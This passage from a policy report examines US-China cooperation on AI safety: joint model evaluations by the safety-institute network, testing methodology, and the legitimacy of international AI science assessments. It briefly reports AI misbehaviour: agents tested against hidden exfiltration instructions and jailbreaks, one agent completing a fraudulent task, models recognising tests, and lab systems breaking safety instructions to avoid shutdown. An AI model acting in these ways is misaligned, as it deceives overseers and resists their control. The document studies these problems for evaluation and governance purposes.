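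The example also exaggerates how much a small change in safety can change behaviour, because it offers only two versions and the powerful one always wins. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model that the group built with Trager. In that model, a safety improvement increases net risk only under restrictive assumptions about how the improvement works and how the race is decided, and the group considers this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Similarly, drivers with seat belts may take more risks, but they usually keep most of the protection.

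There is better evidence that competition itself makes people careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Once one player chose the unsafe option, the other became more likely to do the same. When the researchers controlled for players' position in the race and what had happened so far, general appetite for risk did not significantly predict later choices. A laboratory game leaves out parliaments, armies and much else, but this one supports the idea that careful people can behave recklessly when they are losing.

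*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models how sharing could slow a race. The leading state shares some of its technical knowledge, and a trailing state gives up one kind of technology in return. Both can have reason to keep the bargain without outside enforcement, but when the prize for winning is large, this works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers laboratories that publish every discovery about making AI models stronger as soon as they make it. In an illustrative case, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts. A common limit on their research would stretch this to 69 months. Immediate publication would have the same effect, because no laboratory could get ahead by working faster. Audits that left each laboratory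 free to choose its speed would not slow them. But Gan notes that real laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and that their findings also reach foreign rivals. No government is likely to accept full publication based on such a model.

On these models, a research network does better to measure danger than to make dangerous systems slightly safer. Suppose that, in the example above, both states wrongly believe *r* is 10% and have deployed the powerful version. If a joint test showed that *r* is actually 20%, and both states believed the result, both would have a reason to return to the cautious version. Verification helps in a similar way, because a state can hold back more comfortably if it can check that its rival is doing the same.

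### Research security

Governments already limit what scientists may share. Bucknall and colleagues describe how researchers in the United States may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, which names goods and software that need care before export, including some encryption software. Official guidance also tells academics to consider whether a partner has military links. Few of these checks deal with risks specific to AI safety research.

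American export rules generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly, so a network has good reason to choose publishable topics. But if an American laboratory shows controlled technology to a Chinese visitor, the law can treat this as an export to China. In 2020 the United States also began denying entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's merging of civilian and military technology.

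Both countries also restrict data transfers. An American rule that took effect in April 2025 limits transfers of large sets of health, genetic and other sensitive personal data to China. Since 2022, China has required companies to undergo a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad.

A network can design projects to avoid many of these problems. Scientists can study open-weight models, use invented test data and meet in a third country such as Singapore. Each team can run the agreed test on its own computers and share only the method and the scores. This rules out work on the most secret models but leaves plenty to study, because the 2026 Singapore contributors put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

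### The dispute over copying

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

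Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

Ending scientific exchange would do little to stop distillation, because a company can collect a model's answers through ordinary customer accounts. Joint safety research could still make the problem slightly worse, because a large archive of test transcripts is useful training material, especially if the tested models had their safeguards removed. Institutes could share only their methods, scores and a small random sample of transcripts. A rival could then check some of the grading without receiving enough text to train a strong model.

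The dispute is also a reason to work on verification. Bucknall and colleagues include methods for checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. If engineers on both sides trusted such a method, a Chinese company could use it to answer the accusation without publishing its training data. The company would have to agree to the check, and its American accusers would have to identify the outputs they believe it copied.

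## Testing AI models jointly

Evaluation is one of the harder subjects for rivals to share, yet joint tests are the main work that members of the network of institutes have produced together. They published three between November 2024 and July 2025, and in all three they mostly wanted to learn how to test. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how dangerous any one model is, but they show how far two laboratories can rely on each other's results.

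### How a joint test runs

The institutes first agree on a question they can answer with a few hundred prompts, such as whether a model refuses to help with fraud as often in Korean as in English. Whether a model is safe is too broad a question to test.

Next, the institutes choose the models. Open-weight models are convenient because each institute can run its own copy. The institutes then collect tasks, usually from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. If the test covers several languages, native speakers translate the tasks or correct a machine translation.

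The institutes also have to agree on the test settings, including the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the maximum length of an answer, the tools the model may use, and the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. One institute may then run the whole test, or several may run it separately.

When a task has one right answer, a short program can score it. For open-ended answers, people apply a written standard, or a second language model does so as a "judge". Finally, the institutes compare scores, read the transcripts where the scores differ, correct any mistakes and publish the results.

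### How honest institutes get different scores

Suppose that two institutes give the same model the same 100 tasks. The model always solves 20 of them and never solves 50. It solves each of the other 30 only some of the time, with probability *p* on any one attempt. If an institute allows *k* attempts and counts a task as solved after a single success, the model's chance of solving one of these 30 tasks is

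1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The first institute uses a basic prompt, for which *p* is 0.3, and allows one attempt. Its grading program misses one correct answer in ten because the model writes the answer in an unexpected format. The second institute uses a better prompt, which raises *p* to 0.5, allows five attempts, and has an accurate grading program. The table changes one of these conditions at a time.

| Set-up | Solved from the 20 | Solved from the 30 | Score |
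|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, one attempt, faulty grader | 18 | 8 | 26% |
| Basic prompt, one attempt, accurate grader | 20 | 9 | 29% |
| Better prompt, one attempt, accurate grader | 20 | 15 | 35% |
| Better prompt, five attempts, accurate grader | 20 | 29 | 49% |

The first institute reports 26% and the second 49%, though neither has lied. Of the reasons for the difference, only the grader is a mistake. The prompt and the number of attempts are choices that depend on the question being asked. Someone who wants to know what a patient attacker could get out of the model needs the higher figure, while a company that will use the model once per customer needs something nearer the lower one. When an institute repeats a one-attempt run, chance also moves the score two or three points in either direction.

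In the network's pilot, institutes running the same test on the same model got different scores. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and their technical staff met every week. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that all three gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step through a set of school arithmetic problems. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one.

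The teams shared their code and transcripts and found two causes for the difference in their scores. Their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and they cut off long reasoning at different points. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2% and Britain's 94.8%.

On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 when the American team tested it, 77.5 when Singapore's did and 73.3 when Britain's did. The gap came from differences in method, not a bug. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. The institutes concluded that testers should agree on their methods, and preferably register them, before they start.

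The testers could find the cause of the gap in arithmetic scores only because they could read each other's code. Without that access, a Chinese laboratory that got 90% where the Americans had published 96% could not have told whether the difference came from a formatting problem or a dishonest result.

### The multilingual round

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network summarised in February 2025 and reported in full that June. Nine members took part in the language tests, and the United States helped analyse a separate set of cybersecurity tests. The exercise used two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2.

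For the language tests, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used up to 699 prompts per language to test whether the models would help with violent crime, other crime, breaches of privacy or theft of intellectual property, and whether they would resist "jailbreaks", attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's.

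Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 points of it. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. Both models, however, protected privacy less well in English than in most other languages.

A third model graded the answers, and its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. These differences arose most often when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the grading model marked the answer as acceptable. Translation caused other problems. The Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese answers pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for theft, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in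 2016.

Britain ran the cybersecurity tests, using 40 hacking challenges from a public benchmark and about 130,000 prompts from one that France had developed for internal use. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members agreed on prompts for these tests at the start and so avoided much of the reconciling that had slowed the pilot.

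### The round on AI agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it. Other tasks were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. An agent passed these by doing the work and ignoring the instruction. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large closed model passed 46% of tasks on average and a smaller open-weight model passed 23%. Acceptable answers were far more common in the previous round, but the two rounds used different models and tasks.

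These pass rates measure both safety and competence. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong during execution. A government would therefore be wrong to read "46%" as how often the model behaves safely.

The judge models did worse than before. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. In a few cases the agents also identified the situation as artificial, and one carried out a fraudulent task while advising people to use "such simulations" responsibly.

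Britain led the cybersecurity part. Together with Australia and the EU's AI Office, it ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking challenges from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each challenge, varying one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the scores most. Rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference, and a higher temperature lowered only one model's scores. On the easier benchmark, the models had mixed results on about half the challenges (49% for one model and 57% for the other), succeeding on some attempts and failing on others. The score on such challenges depends largely on the number of attempts, as in the example above. Results became steadier up to about five attempts and hardly improved after that.

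Letting the models write more also brought almost no gain beyond a million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. A year later, the British institute warned that low token budgets can hide what newer models can do in a cyberattack, so findings about test settings can go out of date as models change.

| | Pilot | Multilingual round | Agent round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February and June 2025 | July 2025 |
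| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two agents and two hacking models, all unnamed |
| Tasks | Arithmetic, reading, general knowledge in 14 languages | Harmful requests in 10 languages; cybersecurity | Fraud and data leaks in 9 languages; cybersecurity |
| Main lesson about method | Small differences in set-up can move a score by several points | Judge models miss harmful answers that begin with a warning | Judge models are less reliable still for agents, and many results change from one attempt to the next |

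### Who ran the models

A rival state considering joining an exercise should look at how members divided the work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded each institute's part in all three rounds and found that the leaders always ran the models and built the analysis tools. They found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any round. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks and scored them with its own instruments.

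Canada is rich, so poverty alone cannot explain this, and either country may have preferred its role. But the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring. A Chinese laboratory that only translated prompts and reviewed answers would be in the same position, because it could assure Beijing that the Mandarin was sound but not that the scores were right.

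Adan and colleagues found no further network exercise by November 2026. During 2026 the members worked mainly on written guidance, and the British and American institutes jointly tested a Chinese model without the other members.

### The first guide to good practice

The guide came out in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which takes its author's name from the initials of the renamed network, is for outside evaluators, such as companies and research groups that test other developers' models. It covers ready-made tests that a program or a judge model scores. Evaluators should work in this order:

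1. Write down the purpose of the test and exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose a benchmark that measures this and is neither too easy nor too hard. Check whether the model may have seen the questions in training.
3. Use some of the questions to improve the prompts and settings, and keep the rest unseen for the final score.
4. Record every setting, the version of the model, the company that hosts it, and whether its safeguards were on.
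5. Start with small runs, then make several attempts at each question.
6. Compare a sample of the judge model's decisions with those of people.
7. Read transcripts for cheating, misunderstood instructions and signs that the model recognised a test.
8. Report how uncertain the results are.

The third step guards against the inflated scores that result when an evaluator keeps rewriting a prompt until the model does well on certain questions, then scores it on those same questions. NAAIMES suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, with a smaller share for tuning when the set is very large. With 200 questions, that could mean 4, 150 and 46. The final score is less precise because it uses fewer questions. A score of 50% on 46 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

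The guide does not cover tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. Some of its advice applies to agents, but it leaves out most of what the members tested in 2025 and the tests that would matter most to a rival worried about cyberattacks. It also recommends that evaluators "retain" full logs, but not that they publish them. The members had gone further in February 2026, when they agreed that reports should let others replicate the results, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

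Much of the guide builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency. CAISI (2026) said it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, so a Chinese official could suspect that the guide is really an American standard. But the advice is ordinary laboratory practice, and a Chinese laboratory could follow it without conceding anything.

Members published three papers on unsettled questions alongside the guide, which AISI summarises. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole system, such as a customer-service chatbot with its databases and filters, instead of the model alone. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision the test will inform, then run light tests and go deeper only if those find something. Canada's institute argued for transparency. In February, the members had also failed to settle whether every test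 needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, and how much freedom a standard report form should allow. They plan to work on agents next.

### American tests of Chinese models

The American centre, CAISI, has published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The results are less one-sided than the centre's references to "adversary" systems might suggest. In late 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which solved 40% of the challenges on a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On one mathematics test, however, Kimi scored 93.1% and GPT-5 91.8%. In April 2026 the centre found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

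The most important of these tests for a network is the joint one that the British and American institutes ran on Kimi K3 in July 2026, a week after its release. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on a public benchmark of 41 software flaws, above the 24% of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the strongest models managed on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

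The institutes had switched off the safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full ability. This is a fair way to compare what the models can do, but not what an ordinary customer could do with them, as UK AISI and CAISI state. They also warn that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than those for other models because it rests on a single benchmark. On these figures, the models most capable of a cyberattack were American, so a Chinese official who believed the assessment would have as much reason to worry about American laboratories as about Moonshot.

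Chinese engineers have good grounds to take the ability scores seriously, since they can repeat many of the tests. CAISI's censorship scores are more open to dispute. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with Communist Party talking points 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. American officials see a high score as a defect, but Beijing would more likely see it as compliance with Chinese rules that require developers to control political content.

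The centre has reportedly stopped publishing these scores. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained about this in a letter to the commerce secretary and asked whether the tests would continue. Dropping the scores probably makes the remaining evaluations easier for Chinese readers to accept, but it makes them less useful to those in Congress who want evidence about propaganda.

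The choice of models is a bigger obstacle to legitimacy. Since the centre took the name CAISI in 2025, all the individual models that NIST lists as subjects of its evaluations have been Chinese, most recently GLM-5.3. American models appear in the published results as a standard of comparison. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can better answer a charge of bias because its 2025 risk tests covered models from both countries.

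### China's invitation to pool tests

CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry, made its own offer to pool evaluation resources in the same month as the network's guide. Tanner and colleagues report that it presented the offer, called the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, at a UN technology summit in Geneva from 7 to 10 July 2026.

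Issuing an invitation takes little effort, and CAICT would gain influence over test methods if many organisations accepted. The initiative will be more convincing if CAICT contributes tasks that outsiders can inspect, names the models it tests, includes leading Chinese ones and publishes results that reflect badly on their developers. It also needs to let partners run models themselves, or it will repeat the network's division between those who run tests and those who supply material.

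Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes. A university or company could both take part in CAICT's initiative and follow the network's guide, without any government having to admit a rival to its own group.

### What a rival can check for itself

The network's members agreed at its launch that risk assessments should be reproducible, according to the NIST fact sheet on the event. Whether a rival state can reproduce a result depends mostly on its access to the model and the tasks.

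| Model | Published tasks | Secret tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | The rival can repeat the whole test | The rival can study the same model with its own tasks, but cannot repeat the score |
| Closed, on sale | The rival can repeat the test if the developer accepts its custom, but only with safeguards on and only while that version is available | The rival can look for similar behaviour |
| Closed, unreleased or with safeguards off | The rival can only read the logs, if the institute publishes them | The rival has to take the result on trust |

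The Kimi K3 assessment falls into several of these cells. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment appeared, and the benchmark of 41 flaws is public, so a Chinese laboratory could check Kimi K3's 32% score. It could not check the American models' scores, because those models are closed and were tested with their safeguards off. The claim that Kimi K3 is weak in absolute terms is therefore much easier to verify than the claim that it is far behind the American models.

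The network has made its results harder to check than necessary. Vij and colleagues name their two models but do not reveal which got which score, though an outsider could probably work it out by running both on the published prompts. Seah and colleagues identify their models only by letter, so outsiders cannot repeat a test on "Model B" even though its weights are public. Hiding the names may keep developers friendly and stop newspapers from using a study of method to rank the models, but it removes the main advantage of testing open-weight models.

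If an institute publishes its tasks, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later models can then score well without being more capable. The institute can limit this problem by keeping the tasks secret during the test and releasing them when it retires the benchmark. Before the test, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the task file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. A rival state can then confirm that the released tasks are the ones the institute fixed in advance, but it needs the logs, or a model it can run, to check that the institute reported the answers honestly. Tasks that would teach someone to build a weapon should stay secret even after the benchmark is retired.

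American and Chinese laboratories could start with school arithmetic, as the network did. Each would run one open-weight model from each country on the same public problems, then exchange code and transcripts and look for the causes of any difference in their results. Nobody would learn anything dangerous from the scores. If the laboratories brought their results as close together as Singapore and the United States did in 2024, each would have some reason to believe the other's results on harder questions.

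## Writing a scientific assessment that rival states accept

Officials learn from a joint test how a few models did on a few hundred tasks. To set policy on AI as a whole, they need a shared assessment that draws on thousands of such results and on studies of jobs, crime and health. A rival state can look up every source the assessment cites, but it cannot reproduce the authors' judgement about which studies to include, which risks to put first, or whether to write "may" or "will". It therefore has good reason to ask who made those choices and who could have pressured those people.

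The International AI Safety Report, the UN scientific panel and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) each handle this problem differently. The IPCC has assessed climate research since 1988.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors | Britain named the chair, who leads the writing team | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Bureaus that governments elect |
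| Who writes | Over 30 researchers | The 40 members, with help from UN staff | Hundreds of unpaid scientists |
| What governments may change | Nothing, though their nominees comment on a draft | Nothing | Every line of the summary for policymakers |
| Who pays | Britain provides most of the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund, plus UN staff time | Mostly governments, by voluntary contributions |
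| How disagreement appears | Authors describe where evidence is uncertain | Members may record a dissent, but none has | Authors use fixed terms for confidence and likelihood |
| Policy advice | None | None | None |
| Time between reports | About a year | A year | Six to seven years |

### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio leads the writing team. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to the government-nominated advisory panel, a group of senior scientists, companies and civil society organisations. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate". The government nominees give "technical feedback only", which lets them point out errors but not delete text.

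Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, but under its disclaimer the text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any writer, adviser or supporting government. A state can therefore nominate an adviser without accepting any of the findings.

Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The British state owns the copyright. A Chinese official might therefore suspect that Britain steers the contents, but at least one major finding is awkward for Britain, whose institute mainly tests models before release. Bengio and colleagues warn that such testing has become less reliable because models more often recognise a test, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

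Beijing should worry more about who does the writing. At least nine of the writers work at American universities, although the United States has no official nominee. China has a nominee but little part in the drafting. None of the writers works at a Chinese university or laboratory, though one, Kwan Yee Ng, is at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Two Tsinghua University scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are among the senior advisers. The 18 companies that reviewed the draft included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer.

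Twenty-nine states, the UN, the OECD and the European Union nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only the United States did not nominate one. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not endorsed the declaration, also nominated advisers.

Bengio and colleagues give no reason for the American absence. In the same month, American diplomats argued against the UN panel on the grounds that the UN had exceeded its mandate, but that objection does not apply to a report that Britain hosts. By then the administration had taken "safety" out of its institute's name and told the institute to resist "burdensome" regulation abroad. The administration may have wanted to avoid being linked to a safety report that other governments could use to justify such rules, though this is a guess.

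### The dispute over who would choose the UN panel

Governments negotiated the UN panel for about six months in 2025, and how much influence they would have over it was one of the hardest issues. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for 134 developing countries, wanted a panel similar to the IPCC. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which Iraq delivered that March, proposed a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists. The bloc argued that the panel needed political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, and so should give both states and experts defined roles.

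Richer countries feared political interference. Oweke recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries and so saw the dispute from one side, but the successive drafts fit this account.

In May the negotiators tried to compromise. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a 20-member appointment committee. A plenary of governments would have elected half of it from states' nominees, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half. The June draft dropped both the committee and the plenary, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Secretary-General would instead hold an open call and recommend a closed list of 40 names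 to the General Assembly. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that the G77 and China responded that they could not support the current text.

The Assembly nevertheless adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025 and left the Secretary-General's list unchanged. The developing countries seem to have won a small concession. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the selection gave "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The July draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), has no such wording.

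More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places. The members come from 37 countries, including Iran and Israel. No nationality may have more than two members, and only China, Germany and the United States have two. Chinese and American scientists therefore have an equal share in the writing, which they do not have in Bengio's other report.

### The vote of 117 to 2

In February 2026 the General Assembly voted on the whole list at once. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

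The American representative had asked for the recorded vote. She objected to the panel "as currently constituted" on sovereignty grounds and called it a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

The panel cannot regulate anything, so the last complaint is misdirected. The complaint about the UN's mandate is harder to answer because it concerns legitimacy. If Washington believes that the UN should not assess AI at all, even a flawless report would not resolve its objection.

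Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank. Because the list was closed, Ukraine could not vote against that person alone. A closed list stops governments from rejecting individual scientists whose views they dislike, but it leaves no good way to deal with a well-founded doubt about one member.

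Britain asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures. The resolution had left most of this open. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules, whereas plenaries of governments set such rules for the IPCC and the similar panel on biodiversity.

### How 40 people wrote a report in three months

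The panel first met in March 2026 and published its findings on 1 July, just before governments discussed them in Geneva. Bengio and co-chair Maria Ressa described the work to the General Assembly on 19 June. The following account relies on UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript that may contain small errors.

Members ranked seven subjects by preference and formed a working group on each, from the science of AI to human rights. Every member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from all the groups formed an editorial team, which met weekly. Near the end of the process, each member could read the whole report and approve or reject it. A member who rejected it could not block publication but could have the disagreement printed at the end, though nobody did.

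Ressa told delegates that reaching agreement across national lines had been "remarkably easy" on most issues, and that members had argued more about the balance between risks and opportunities. As a co-chair, she has an interest in presenting the panel as united, but the report offers some support for her account. Chinese, American and Russian members put their names to its findings that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

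The names of the panel's members are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its findings as a "broad consensus" and does not require any member to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which members doubted which sentences.

Consensus also limits what the report can contain. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Suppose that ten members put the chance of a disaster at 2%, twenty at 10% and ten at 30%. All 40 could sign a statement that the chance was at least 2%, but a government that read only that statement would not learn that 30 of them put it at 10% or more. If the panel published the spread of estimates, a sceptical government could also see how many experts shared its doubts.

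### Where description turns into advice

Neither AI assessment recommends policies. The UN panel's co-chairs wanted to keep politics out of its evidence, but some of its supporters had hoped for advice. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked for "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China's delegate hoped for something similar. India belongs to the same bloc, but its delegate wanted the panel to avoid "policy prescription", and Switzerland agreed.

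The panel did not entirely keep to its rule. In the July report, its members call for more sustained talks between developers, governments and scientists, and describe a "United Nations-based platform" as "one promising option" for hosting them. An American official who already thinks the UN is overreaching could read this as the UN recommending itself. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, answering to the panel on content, and nine officials from UN agencies and departments served as rapporteurs. Britain asked in June how panel members and others had divided the drafting, and the answer matters for passages such as the one about a UN platform.

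The General Assembly also barred the panel from covering military AI, so the members left out autonomous weapons and any misuse of biology and chemistry in the military domain. The exclusion made the panel acceptable to more governments, and Russia's delegate insisted on it again in June. But it also removed the subject on which rivals distrust each other most. For example, the report does not cover how likely an American AI system is to misread a radar signal, which a Chinese general might want to know.

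### What government approval does for the climate panel

In the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists remain responsible for the underlying chapters and attend the approval session to make sure the summary still matches those chapters.

Approval is slow, and Oweke observes that it has become harder as climate change has become more political. It can also weaken the text. In 2014, governments meeting in Berlin removed figures showing emissions by countries' income group from a summary, because some feared the grouping would affect negotiations over who should cut emissions. The figures remained in the longer report, which fewer officials read.

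Governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have approved. In 2021, IPCC member governments, including the large oil exporters Saudi Arabia and Russia, accepted the statement that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. This was stronger than earlier IPCC wording, so government approval does not always weaken the scientific conclusions.

But approving a summary only loosely commits a government to it. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC, although American officials had helped approve its summaries for three decades.

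Line-by-line approval would probably work less well for AI. China's delegate told the Assembly that the panel should encourage open-source AI, so China would have a reason to soften the warning that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. The United States would have a reason to soften the passages on how few companies and countries control the technology. Each could accept the other's changes in return for its own, and the summary would lose two of its more useful findings.

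The delay would also be a problem because a text that governments had argued over for even one year would describe models that few people still used. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Five months later, the UN panel expected that agents would soon handle tasks of days or weeks if the trend continued.

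### The July 2026 critique

A week after the UN report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that readers had to take the panel's independence on trust. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, stressed that they had no evidence of improper influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had supported creating the panel and had served on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

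Their best-supported point concerns members' private interests. Members must disclose these to the UN, but the UN has not published the declarations. The report lists each member's country but not their employer. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. In June, the EU asked the co-chairs how they manage conflicts of interest, according to the *EU Statement* published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

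Ressa's reply addressed some of this. She said that members update their disclosures continually, that the panel limits who can attend meetings and see documents, and that members raise any concerns about undue influence with one another. These are sensible safeguards, but outsiders cannot check any of them. Tucker and colleagues point to the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

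Publication would help readers assess objections like Ukraine's. The panel lists GigaChat, a model from Russia's state-controlled Sber bank, among examples of open-weight AI, and cites material from American developers on their own systems. These references may be justified, but a reader who doubts them cannot find out whether a member with a stake in one of those companies wrote or reviewed the passage.

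The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from technology wealth. The UN names the donors but does not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can connect a government's money with a particular report. They also want to separate the panel from its secretariat, which the UN's digital technology office coordinates and which has its own policy goals. Oweke adds that governments had not wanted to give that office the job. A Chinese reader may notice that all three donor governments take part in the network of institutes, Japan as a member and Germany and Spain through the EU.

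The criticism about disagreement is partly right. The panel devotes a section to questions that researchers cannot yet answer, including what AI will do to jobs and how much it helps people who want to make biological weapons. But the section does not show where the panel's members disagreed, although their mandate, as the report describes it, includes documenting scientific disagreements.

Tucker and colleagues fault the panel for criticising developers' tests of their own models and then relying on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Their main example is an estimate of how fast the length of tasks that agents can complete is growing. This example is less convincing, because the estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models and does not build them. METR depends on developers for some access, but so do the government institutes. The general point still holds, because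 the panel does not explain how it adjusts for evidence that companies produce about themselves.

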